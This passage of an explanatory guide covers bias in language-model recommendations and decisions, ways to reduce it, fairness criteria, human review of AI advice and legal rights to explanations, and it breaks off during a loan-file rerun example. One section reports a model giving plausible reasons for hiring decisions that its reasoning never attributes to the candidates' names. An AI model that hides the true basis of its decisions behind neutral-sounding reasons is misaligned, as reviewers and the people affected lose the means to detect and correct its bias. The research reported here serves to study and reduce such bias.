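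These models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are old, so the size of the preference may have changed. It still matters for name-swap tests, because a large company may use a language model to write its product descriptions when a small one does not. The auditor may then conclude that the tested model prefers the large company's brand when it actually prefers the style of the description. She can avoid this by having the same writer describe both products.

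### Companies and sectors in investment advice

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, looked for preferences among 427 large American companies. They gave six models equally many arguments for buying and for selling a company's shares, each predicting a price change of 5%, and asked for a decision. They repeated this ten times per company in random order and calculated

$$\pi = \frac{|N_{\text{buy}} - N_{\text{sell}}|}{10}.$$

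A model scores 0.8 whether it decides to buy nine times out of ten or to sell nine times out of ten, so the score measures how consistently a model favors one decision but not which decision it favors. The scores alone therefore don't support the paper's claim that most models prefer large companies. DeepSeek-V3 was more consistent about the largest quarter of the companies (0.86) than about the smallest (0.67), while GPT-4.1 scored nearly the same on both (0.43 and 0.40). A model that chose at random would still average about 0.25, because ten random choices seldom split evenly between buying and selling.

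Sector leanings also varied by model. Llama 4 Scout was most consistent about energy companies, DeepSeek-V3 about technology and Qwen3-235B about utilities. For each model, the researchers tested the difference between the highest and lowest of 11 sectors. This exaggerates the difference's significance, because the highest and lowest of any 11 noisy figures will differ somewhat by chance. An investor can conclude that two models may give different advice on the same evidence, but not that models in general favor a particular sector.

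Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, examined whether models favour artificial intelligence (AI). They asked 11 models for lists of five recommendations, using prompts that did not mention AI. It appeared in 41% of the investment lists and in nearly all the lists of start-up ideas and subjects to study. The researchers call this prominence rather than bias, because nobody can say how often AI should appear.

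They then asked the models to estimate salaries, and checked the estimates against official American wage records. When they changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to a matching AI-related one, the models' estimates rose by 10.2%. The recorded salaries for the same pairs of jobs differed by 2.7%, so the models exaggerated a real difference. This is a good reason to check the models' investment advice against other sources, though it doesn't prove that the advice is too favourable to AI companies.

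### From small preferences to a concentrated market

A preference too small to harm any one shopper can still harm sellers. Suppose two products are equally good and 55% of shoppers slightly prefer the first. If all shoppers choose for themselves, the first product gets 55% of sales. If they all buy what a model recommends, and a slight bias makes the model recommend the first product every time, that product gets 100% of sales, though no shopper is worse off at the time of purchase. Individual shoppers' quirks partly cancel out, but a model that everyone uses applies the same quirk to every sale. The first product may also collect more reviews and articles, which could strengthen the preference in later models.

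Researchers have seen parts of this process, mostly in experiments. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, some brands of stapler made no sales. The models did not all have the same favourites. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Such differences would weaken the effect if shoppers used a variety of models. But *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which three separately trained models had the same favourite carrier on the first day. That market had only 50 customers and 20 carriers, and the carriers set prices by a fixed rule and could not leave.

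*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that models' choices are more uniform than people's, but calls the consequences for consumer markets "underexplored". The audit by Monaco and colleagues found that mentions were unevenly distributed in commercial models' answers, but it did not measure what anyone bought. These studies are therefore evidence that recommendations are concentrated, while concentration in sales remains a prediction from models and simulations. A model update might provide a test, because the products' shares in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop changed substantially when they switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. A retailer with enough customers who shop through one model could check whether its real sales change abruptly on the day of an update.

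## Reducing a bias that has been found

Once a paired test shows that an applicant's religion changes the model's verdict, the bank can intervene at several points between the loan file and the decision.

| Remedy | What it changes | Access needed | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the attribute | The input | The prompt | Preparing every file | Proxies remain |
| Tell the model to ignore it | The instructions | The prompt | Almost none | Works on simple prompts only |
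| Ask for reasoning first | The text before the verdict | The prompt | Longer answers | The bias returns behind neutral reasons |
| Score the reasoning | The vote over many answers | Readable reasoning | Dozens of runs per file | Misses bias that the reasoning doesn't mention |
| Train the model further | The weights | The weights or a training service | Data and computing | Covers only the biases in the training examples |
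| Edit the activations | The internal computation | The weights | Some loss of ability | Leaves traces or tilts the other way |

### Removing the attribute from the file

One way to reduce a bias is to delete the attribute from the input, since a model cannot respond to a word it never receives. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, five models scored pairs of Japanese résumés that differed only in the first name, and gave women about 0.16 points more on a ten-point scale. Deleting the name removed almost all of this advantage, but that had to happen, because the two résumés in each pair are identical without the name. Replacing the name with a placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse 42% of those requests.

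A résumé can reveal an applicant's ethnicity and gender even without a name. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) created 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of a particular ethnicity and gender. The models identified the ethnicity almost perfectly, and languages alone were enough for Gemini 3 Flash. Hobbies and activities revealed the gender. The models tended to favour résumés with details associated with Chinese and white men, although none of the added details mattered for the jobs. The details were deliberately stereotypical, so an ordinary résumé would reveal less. An employer could delete such details along with the name, but would lose useful information whenever a language is a qualification for the job.

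### Telling the model to ignore it

Early tests of anti-bias instructions were encouraging. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether such instructions still work when the prompt resembles a real hiring task. They took more than 100 real résumés of IT workers, made versions of each with typically Black and typically white names for men and women, and asked models whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on equal opportunity.

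With a simple prompt, the average race gap was at most 2 percentage points for every model. The researchers then added a company name (Meta), the job locations and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, the gap rose to 11.6 points for Mistral Small 24B, 10.3 for Gemma 3 12B, 8.9 for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6.6 for GPT-4o. All these gaps favoured Black candidates, and most of the gender gaps favoured women. Deleting the passages that praised diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

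The best wording depends on the model, so the bank could not solve this by using one wording everywhere. On the Meta prompt, the legal reminder gave GPT-4o its smallest race gap, 1.3 points, but gave Claude Sonnet 4 its largest, 11.3 points.

Newer models have the same problem. The Japanese study, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, tested an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely. The advantage for women fell only from 0.16 to 0.14 points, a change that could be due to chance, but the study tested only one wording of the instruction. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), two models that graded student work still marked down informal writing when the prompt told them not to.

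An instruction can also change decisions without making them more like those of a model that doesn't know the attribute. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) asked GPT-4.1 and the small open model Qwen2.5-7B to make yes-or-no decisions about people, with and without stating their race and gender. For GPT-4.1, mentioning race and gender changed the difference between the scores of "yes" and "no" by 3.85 on average, enough to turn a 50% chance of "yes" into 98%.

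Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore race and gender increased the average distance from its blind answers to 4.64. Asking it what it would have decided without knowing them increased the distance to 9.24. The differences between groups mostly shrank, but some reversed. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when the researchers asked it to imagine not knowing race and gender. Part of the extra distance may come from adding any instruction, because the blind prompts had none.

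Christian and Mazor reduced the bias by giving a copy of each model a version of the prompt without race and gender, then showing the copy's answer to the original model. The model usually adopted that answer, and the significant differences between groups disappeared. The copy has to start a new conversation. When the redacted prompt instead followed the original and the model was told to forget the original, its answers were still far from the copy's. The models were also poor at removing the information themselves. Qwen, for example, left gendered pronouns in most of the requests it wrote to its copy. A bank can avoid both problems by having a separate program remove race and gender from the file and then using the copy's answer directly, though any proxies for them will remain in the file.

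### Asking for reasoning first

Asking a model to reason before it decides sometimes reduces a bias, but not reliably. When Karvonen and Marks asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision, Gemini's race gap on the Meta prompt fell from 8.4 points to 0.2, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.6 to 3.9. They then told the models to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%, and the gaps rose to 7.2 and 4.6 points. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from 87% to 47%, so the stricter standard may have made many more of its candidates borderline. Tan and colleagues found that asking for a short rationale did not consistently make decisions fairer and sometimes increased the disparities.

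The reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, but found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4, which can reason at greater length, changed its decision when the name changed. They found no acknowledgment of the influence in its reasoning. Claude recommended interviewing "Tamika Williams" because her technical skills from government work were transferable. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because he lacked experience at a modern technology company.

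### Scoring the reasoning for fairness

Hall, Subbiah and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models*, have a model reason through a decision many times, then give less weight to the reasoning that a second, small model scores as more biased. To train this second model, called the fairness reward model, they had Llama models answer about 4,400 questions designed to elicit stereotypes. GPT-4o-mini labelled each of the 255,000 reasoning steps in the answers as biased or unbiased, and the fairness reward model was trained to predict these labels.

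For a new decision, a program generates 32 chains of thought. The reward model scores every step between 0 and 1, and the average for chain $k$ is $r_k$. The program then takes a vote in which each chain has the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

A smaller $\tau$ gives the fairer-looking chains more influence. In one example, a model had to judge whether a 21-year-old Black defendant would reoffend. In one chain, which scored 0.70, the model cited reoffending rates for his demographic group and concluded that the risk was high. In another, which scored 0.93, it called his race a neutral factor and concluded that the risk was low. With $\tau = 0.2$, the second chain counts about 3.2 times as much as the first. If 20 chains resembled the first and 12 the second, an ordinary vote would give "high risk", but the weighted vote would give "low risk" by about 38 to 20.

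The researchers tested the method on American court records, online comments and short biographies, using a Llama model with 3 billion weights. On the court records, the gap between Black and white defendants in how often the model wrongly predicted reoffending fell by 25% to 75%, with no significant loss of accuracy. Telling the model to be fair also helped in some tests, but made it much less accurate.

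The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on 75% of a sample of steps, but most steps were unbiased, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the humans was 0.23, compared with 0.61 between the humans. The scorer also gives every step equal weight. A chain that mentioned a racial stereotype and then disregarded it got nearly the same score as one that used the stereotype in its conclusion.

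Hall and colleagues expect the scorer to work best on openly biased reasoning and to miss biases that appear only in statistics. The hiring gaps in the previous experiment appeared only in statistics. A scorer would not have penalised Claude's reasoning about either Tamika Williams or Todd Baker, so this method would probably not have closed those gaps.

### Training the model further

A developer can reduce bias in the model's weights, so that users don't need special prompts. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that further training reduced both explicit and implicit stereotypes, though gender remained the worst category. *Acmite* (2026) grouped biased expressions into recurring stereotypes and trained models to rely on them less. This reduced gender bias on six benchmarks in three families of models and largely preserved their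 general abilities, but the method has not been shown to work for race, religion or age. *Acmite* also warns that a model with little bias in question answering can still have strong stereotypical associations, so a developer who tests only one format may stop too early.

### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks's own remedy changes the activations while the model reads the résumé. They first ran each model on artificial descriptions of people, written by a language model, and averaged the activations $h$ for each group. If $r_B$ and $r_W$ are the averages for Black and white people, the edit is

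$$u = \frac{r_B - r_W}{\lVert r_B - r_W \rVert}, \qquad b = \frac{u \cdot r_B + u \cdot r_W}{2}, \qquad h' = h - (u \cdot h - b)\,u.$$

Here $u$ is the direction from one average to the other, and $b$ is the readout halfway between them. The full method also rescales the activations when it computes $u$, so that a few large ones don't dominate. It makes the same edit for gender, at every token and in every layer.

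For example, suppose there are only two activations, and their averages are (4, 6) for Black people and (1, 2) for white people. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so $u$ is (0.6, 0.8). The readouts along $u$ are 7.2 and 2.2, and their midpoint is 4.7.

Suppose a résumé with a Black name gives the activations (6, 4). Its readout is 6.8, which is 2.1 too high, so the edit subtracts 2.1 × (0.6, 0.8) and arrives at (4.74, 2.32). The same résumé with a white name gives (3, 0) and a readout of 1.8, which is 2.9 too low. Adding 2.9 × (0.6, 0.8) also gives (4.74, 2.32). The edit moves both points along $u$ to the line halfway between the groups. In this example they land on the same point, so later layers receive the same activations for both résumés.

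The edit removes only the part of the difference that lies along $u$. In the example, if the white name had given (3, 0.5), the edit would have moved it to (4.5, 2.5), and the two versions would still differ. The edit also removes any other information along $u$, so two candidates whose experience differed in that direction would become harder to distinguish. Simple ablation, which sets the readout to 0 instead of 4.7, would push every résumé outside the normal range. In early trials it left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

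The table gives the gaps in interview rates for the four open models, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive number means that Black or female candidates had the higher interview rate. The realistic prompt is the one about Meta.

| Model | Race, simple prompt | Race, realistic prompt | Race, after edit | Gender, realistic prompt | Gender, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
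| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |

The directions came from artificial descriptions but still worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that the models represent race in a similar way in both. The edit also reduced a bias that came through a proxy for race. When résumés without names mentioned an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, Gemma 3 12B accepted them 7.6 points more often than those that mentioned Georgetown or Emory. The edit overcorrected this, and the model then accepted them 2.1 points less often.

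Karvonen and Marks write that the edit always reduced bias to below 2.5 points, but this holds only for averages over four instructions. An employer would use one instruction, and with single instructions the gap reached 4.5 points in favour of Georgetown and Emory and 5.4 points in favour of women.

The edit reduced accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one. It also changed the share of candidates that the models accepted. On the Meta prompt, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both after it. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but closing the gap does not explain why the new rate is higher than both old rates.

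These results come from models released in 2024 and 2025. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests related edits on an older model, Llama-2-7B. Its edits try to convert activations from one gender to the other instead of moving them to the middle, so the comparison is indirect. Probes could identify the original gender 78% of the time before any edit, and between 89% and 99% of the time after edits by three established methods. The paper's own, more thorough method lowered the probes' accuracy to 63%, but the accuracy of a probe for the person's profession also fell, from 56% to 50%. An edit can therefore change a model's output while leaving, or even adding, information about the attribute that a later layer might use.

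A bank that rents its model over the internet cannot edit the model's activations, though it may be able to buy further training from the developer. Scoring the reasoning requires only text, but many services hide the full chain of thought. The bank can still remove information from the input, reword the prompt or ask for reasons, but of these only removal reliably keeps the attribute itself from the model. If the remaining information is still too strong a proxy for the attribute, the bank can switch to a model it can run itself or stop using a model for that decision.

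### Choosing what counts as fair

The two main experiments also measured different things. Karvonen and Marks measured whether the model made equal decisions for candidates who differ only in name. Hall and colleagues used equalized odds, which compares how often the model is right about people in each group. For loans, equalized odds requires the approval rate among applicants who would repay to be the same in every group, and likewise the approval rate among those who would not. Equalized opportunity requires this only for applicants who would repay.

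A model that meets one fairness criterion can fail another if the groups repay at different rates. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one district would repay, and 50 of 100 in another. In both districts the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would not, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved | 72 of 80 | 45 of 50 |
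| Would default, approved | 4 of 20 | 10 of 50 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 76% | 55% |
| Share of approved applicants who repay | 95% | 82% |

Someone who thinks that fairness means equal approval rates will object to the 76% and 55%. Someone who thinks an approval should carry the same risk everywhere will object to the 95% and 82%. Adjusting the model can't satisfy everyone. If $q$ is the share of a group that would repay, and the model approves a share $t$ of those people and a share $f$ of the others, then

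$$\text{approval rate} = tq + f(1-q), \qquad \text{share of approved who repay} = \frac{tq}{tq + f(1-q)}.$$

If $t$ and $f$ are the same in both districts but $q$ differs, the approval rates differ too, unless $t$ equals $f$, in which case the model cannot distinguish good borrowers from bad ones. The share of approved applicants who repay also differs, unless the model never approves anyone who would default.

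The bank therefore has to decide which criterion matters before it can say whether a remedy worked, and it has to be able to measure that criterion. It can't measure equalized odds because it has no outcomes for the applicants it refused, but it can run a paired test, which doesn't need outcomes.

### Testing again after each change

The retest should use the bank's real prompt, including its lending policy, the required answer format and the actual approval standard. All four open models in the hiring experiment would have passed a test that used a simple prompt. The bank should run the same files with and without the remedy and repeat the comparison on new files, because a wording chosen because it worked on one set may not work on another.

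The retest also needs enough files to detect the bias if it is still there. The bank's first test of religion found a gap of 2 points in 1,000 pairs of files. Suppose that after the change, the church version does better in 12 pairs and the mosque version in 8. The gap is now 0.4 points, with a 95% range from about −0.5 to 1.3, so the bank can conclude that the bias has shrunk. If the bank had tested only 100 pairs, and each version had done better in one, the range would be about −2.8 to 2.8 points, and the original bias could still be there in full.

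Besides religion itself, the bank should vary likely proxies for it, such as volunteering or the applicant's school, and look for gaps in both directions, since a correction can overshoot. It should repeat its tests for other attributes and compare the overall approval rate with the rate before the correction. If approvals have risen from 50% to 65%, the remedy has changed the bank's lending standard as well as its fairness. The bank should also give the model some files with clear-cut answers, to check that it still responds to a bankruptcy or an implausible income.

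A later change can undo the remedy. In the hiring experiment, a company description was enough to produce large gaps. Equal approval rates don't guarantee that the remedy will last, because internal differences between groups can exist even when the rates are equal, as Tripathy and Buckmann found. The bank should therefore keep its test files and rerun them after every such change.

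## Deciding how far to rely on a model's advice

A bank that can't remove every bias from its model can still have an employee review each recommendation. Many employers and regulators count on this safeguard, but it works only if the reviewer notices when the model is wrong and overrules it.

### Whether reviewers correct a biased recommendation

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, participants read five short résumés and had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white and two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Names and memberships of student and heritage societies signalled their race, and earlier raters had judged the four about equally qualified. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial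 in which a participant chose that candidate.

Each participant did this four times, the first time without AI recommendations. In the other three rounds, which came in random order, a simulated AI gave balanced, moderately biased or severely biased recommendations. The researchers based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked such résumés. In the severe version, the AI recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. These are the estimates for well-paid jobs.

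| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants chose more white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against them | 0% | 9% |

Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only slightly. The results for low-paid jobs were similar, with 85% and 14% in the severe rounds.

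The 90% figure exaggerates the effect on individual candidates. Participants had to choose three of the four qualified candidates, so every selection included two from one group and one from the other. If 90% of selections favour white candidates, each white candidate gets an interview 95% of the time and each of the others 55% of the time. Without AI, everyone's chance was about 75%, so the drop for the other candidates is about 20 percentage points, which is still serious.

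The candidates were also equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and some may have used it to break a tie. The experiment shows that reviewers fail to filter out a model's bias among similar candidates, where it is most likely to decide the outcome, but not that they would pass over a clearly better candidate.

Distrusting the AI did little to protect people from its bias. Participants who called its recommendations poor still moved about 45 points towards non-white candidates for well-paid jobs when the AI severely favoured those candidates. Experience of hiring made no detectable difference, although few participants can have been professional recruiters. Some participants first took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task that employers use in training on unconscious bias. They chose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13%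 more often, but no comparison between individual groups was significant. The effect also depended on the status of the job, and the researchers don't report that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

The Brookings article *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* concludes that rules requiring a human in the loop are not enough. Without AI, participants in the underlying study treated the groups equally, so a biased AI could only make matters worse. But *Computer says 'no'* (2023) cites a field study by Pisanelli in which screening with a simple language model reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two thirds compared with human recruiters. A bank should therefore compare the model and its reviewer with how it made decisions before, as well as with the ideal of no bias.

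### Whether written reasons improve judgement

The simulated AI in that experiment gave no reasons. Evidence is mixed on whether reading a model's reasons helps a reviewer spot its mistakes. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that people relied more on an AI's predictions when a language model explained them, but did not make more accurate decisions or judge their own accuracy better. They were better at telling which predictions to follow when they saw no explanations. More persuasive explanations also made decisions slower.

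*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a large benefit from explanations on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school entrance test. The model alone was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, worse than if they had copied every answer. With explanations written by a language model they scored 72.5%, and with explanations by experts 55.5%. The reported statistics imply that only 80 or 90 people took part, or about 20 in each condition.

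The 72.5% cannot be the result of blind trust. Let $a$ be the share of the model's right answers that people accepted and $r$ the share of its wrong answers that they replaced with the right one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.6\,a + 0.4\,r.$$

People who saw only the answers accepted 62.5% of the right ones ($a$) and corrected 27.5% of the wrong ones ($r$), which gives their 48.5% accuracy. To reach 72.5%, people who read the explanations must have corrected at least 31% of the wrong answers, even if they accepted every right one.

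The two studies may differ because their readers could check different things. An LSAT question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can spot a bad argument. A loan officer who reads that two missed payments make the applicant a high risk can check that the payments were missed. But she can't tell from the text whether they led the model to its verdict, and models can justify either verdict convincingly. Written reasons are therefore more likely to raise trust than to improve judgement about loans and forecasts.

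In a study reported in *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whether one party should trust another, with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. Both would rise if the explanations were mostly right, even if the volunteers accepted them without checking, so the study doesn't show whether explanations help people decide how far to rely on a model's advice.

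Showing a reviewer how unsure the model is may work better than showing her an argument. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites two studies in which explanations of uncertainty drew attention to inconsistencies and may have reduced overreliance. In the LSAT results, however, people who saw the model's probabilities were no more accurate overall than those who saw only its answers. They corrected more of the model's wrong answers (35% versus 27.5%) but accepted fewer of its right ones (55% versus 62.5%).

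### The comparison with human decision-makers

A defender of the model can object that the bank never had full explanations from its loan officers either. The argument has three premises.

1. People often cannot say what caused their own decisions.
2. Society nevertheless lets them decide about loans and jobs.
3. If a person and a model are equally opaque and equally reliable, the same standard should apply to both.

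It follows that a bank may use a model whose reasons are no better than a loan officer's.

Good evidence supports the first premise. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked. Language models' choices are also affected by position, and their explanations also leave it out.

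The second premise is true but omits the safeguards around a loan officer's decisions. The bank trains her, limits how much she can lend, hears appeals and can dismiss her. The third premise requires people and models to be alike in every way that matters to the standard, but they differ in at least three such ways.

One model can repeat the same error in many cases. Suppose each of five banks has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a creditworthy applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse her is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model, and it misreads her file the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Most real cases fall between these two, because banks use different prompts and models sample their answers. The hiring experiment suggests that human reviewers mostly pass a model's errors on rather than making them more varied. However, a shared error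 gives an auditor more cases in which to find it, and a developer can correct it everywhere at once.

Nobody can sue a model, dismiss it or call it as a witness. The same is true of a credit scorecard, and the bank answers for both, so this doesn't by itself rule out using a model. But the person who answers for a decision must know enough about it to defend or reverse it, and she can't do that by repeating the model's own explanation. When a bank buys its system from another company, someone must also establish which of them is responsible.

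The last difference favours the model. A bank can submit the same file to a model again with a different postcode, but it can't make a loan officer forget the applicant and decide again. The reruns can reveal an influence that would appear in neither the officer's explanation nor the model's. They take little money or time, so it is reasonable to expect them from anyone who uses a model for decisions about people.

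The objection is therefore right about complete explanations. Loan officers don't give them, and a bank that waited for one from a model would never get it. The bank should still test the model, because the fact that we can't run such tests on people was never a reason to trust people more.

### When a tested record is enough

Some philosophers argue that tested reliability can replace explanation, as Alex John London did for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they were right to, because they had good evidence that it relieved pain. On this view, a patient should prefer the more accurate of two systems, even if nobody can explain how it works.

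The argument is strong when a task has many similar cases with known outcomes. Suppose the bank uses a model only to copy an applicant's income from her payslips. An employee can check a sample against the documents, and it makes no difference how the model reads them. If she finds no errors in $n$ cases, the error rate is, with 95% confidence, below about

$$\frac{3}{n},$$

so 300 cases without an error still allow a rate of up to 1%. The bank can decide whether that is good enough. It needs a new sample if the payslips start to arrive in another format, because the record covers only cases like those in the sample.

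A long record of calibration comes close to justifying reliance on a model's forecasts without an explanation. Loan decisions lack such a record, partly because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A record also can't show whether the model was wrong about a particular applicant. If 90% of its refusals are correct, one in ten refused applicants should have had the loan, but the figure doesn't identify them. To contest a refusal, an applicant has to know what it was based on.

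The law forbids the use of some factors, even when they predict well. A model may be accurate partly because it uses them, and its accuracy score cannot show whether it does.

London's comparison also depends on controlled trials, in which researchers give a drug to some people and not to others. A bank could do something similar by lending to a random sample of the applicants the model would reject. Few banks would want to do this on a large scale because they would lose money on many of those loans.

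### What an affected person can demand

The law in late 2026 gives people several ways to challenge a model's decision, but only some of them lead to an explanation.

In the EU, the strongest right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. The company that made the assessment told her it had given certain data "equal weighting", and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. The Court held that she could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. If the score she received differed from the one the operator used, the company would have to explain the difference.

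A model's self-written reasons don't meet this standard on their own, because they may not reflect how the model reached its result. Publishing the weights wouldn't help either, because the Court ruled out both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. It added that a system's complexity doesn't release a company from the duty to explain. For a bank, the most useful part of the ruling is that a national court may accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can produce such an account by rerunning the file with the data changed.

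The company can't refuse just by claiming a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. The right mainly covers decisions "based solely on automated processing", but the Court reads that phrase broadly. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that under the Court's 2023 SCHUFA ruling, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It is less certain how courts will treat decisions by an employee who nearly always agrees with the bank's own model.

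Article 86 of the EU's AI Act will cover more decisions, because it also applies when a person makes the final choice. People whom a high-risk system has significantly affected will be entitled to a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit assessment and recruitment are listed as high-risk uses, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for them to 2 December 2027, and applicants probably can't rely on Article 86 before then. No court has yet said how accurate the account must be. A bank could use the model's own reasons to help draft it, but they don't describe the system's role, and using them unchecked would be risky.

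American credit law is older and in one respect stricter. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. According to the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. If a model attributes a refusal to missed payments, its explanation meets this standard only if the missed payments mattered and nothing of similar weight is missing. If religion was a principal reason, the lender would have to admit illegal discrimination in the notice or, by leaving religion out, break the rule on reasons as well.

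Job applicants have no comparable right to reasons under American federal law. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a 2023 lawsuit, Derek Mobley says that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and he alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The plaintiffs rely largely on disparate impact, where a practice harms one group much more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HR Dive (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin confirmed in March 2026 that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims based on age.

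The case also bears on who is responsible. The court accepted that Workday could plausibly be its customers' agent, because they may have delegated to it the job of rejecting and advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In 2025 the court provisionally let applicants over 40 proceed together, treating the use of the software as a single policy (Akin Gump, *District Court Grants Preliminary Certification of Collective Action for Discrimination Claim*). Workday disputed this in November 2026, arguing that applicants can't show that the tools affected them all in the same way (Hoff, *Workday Seeks To Unwind Collective In AI Hiring Bias Suit*, 2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that a hearing on the wider class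 action is due in March. Workday denies discriminating, and no court has found that it did.

A model's self-written reasons would be a poor defence against such a claim, because each rejection can come with a plausible reason unrelated to age while the software still rejects far more older applicants. Applicants can make their case without the model's reasons, but they need data on whom it rejected, which can be hard to get. Judge Lin dismissed one plaintiff's disability claim because it contained no facts about how the software discriminated, but she let the plaintiff amend it. The amended complaint points to career gaps and medical leave as possible proxies for illness. Many applicants don't know that an employer used AI, which experts cited by Boursorama suggest is one reason there have been so few lawsuits.

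An executive order of April 2025 directed US federal agencies to stop enforcing civil rights law on the basis of disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. Private plaintiffs can still sue on that basis, as the lawyers in Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* point out.

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, takes a different approach for people who already have a job. It became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), and applies from 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, an employer that relies primarily on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone must have a person corroborate the output from the underlying information or from other evidence, such as personnel records or witness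 interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it. The employer must also tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system, and the employee can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

The law requires independent evidence that the system's conclusion is right, not an explanation of how the system reached it. An employer can supply that evidence even for a completely opaque model. The model's own reasons can't count as corroboration, because they are further output from the same system. The weak point is that the reviewer knows the system's conclusion before she starts to look for support. The law also leaves out hiring, promotion and independent contractors. The governor vetoed an earlier version in 2025 that would have covered all three.

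### Whether to use the verdict on the loan

Suppose the bank has already run paired tests on many borderline files with its real prompt and found no gap that it considers unacceptable. An application then arrives that shows two missed payments. The employee reads it and writes down her own verdict, which is to decline, before she sees the model's, so that the model's verdict can't influence hers. A program then submits four versions of the file to the model, 200 times each.

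| Version of the file | "Decline" in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 192 (96%) |
| Without the two missed payments | 60 (30%) |
| With a quarter less debt | 70 (35%) |
| With a postcode in another district | 190 (95%) |

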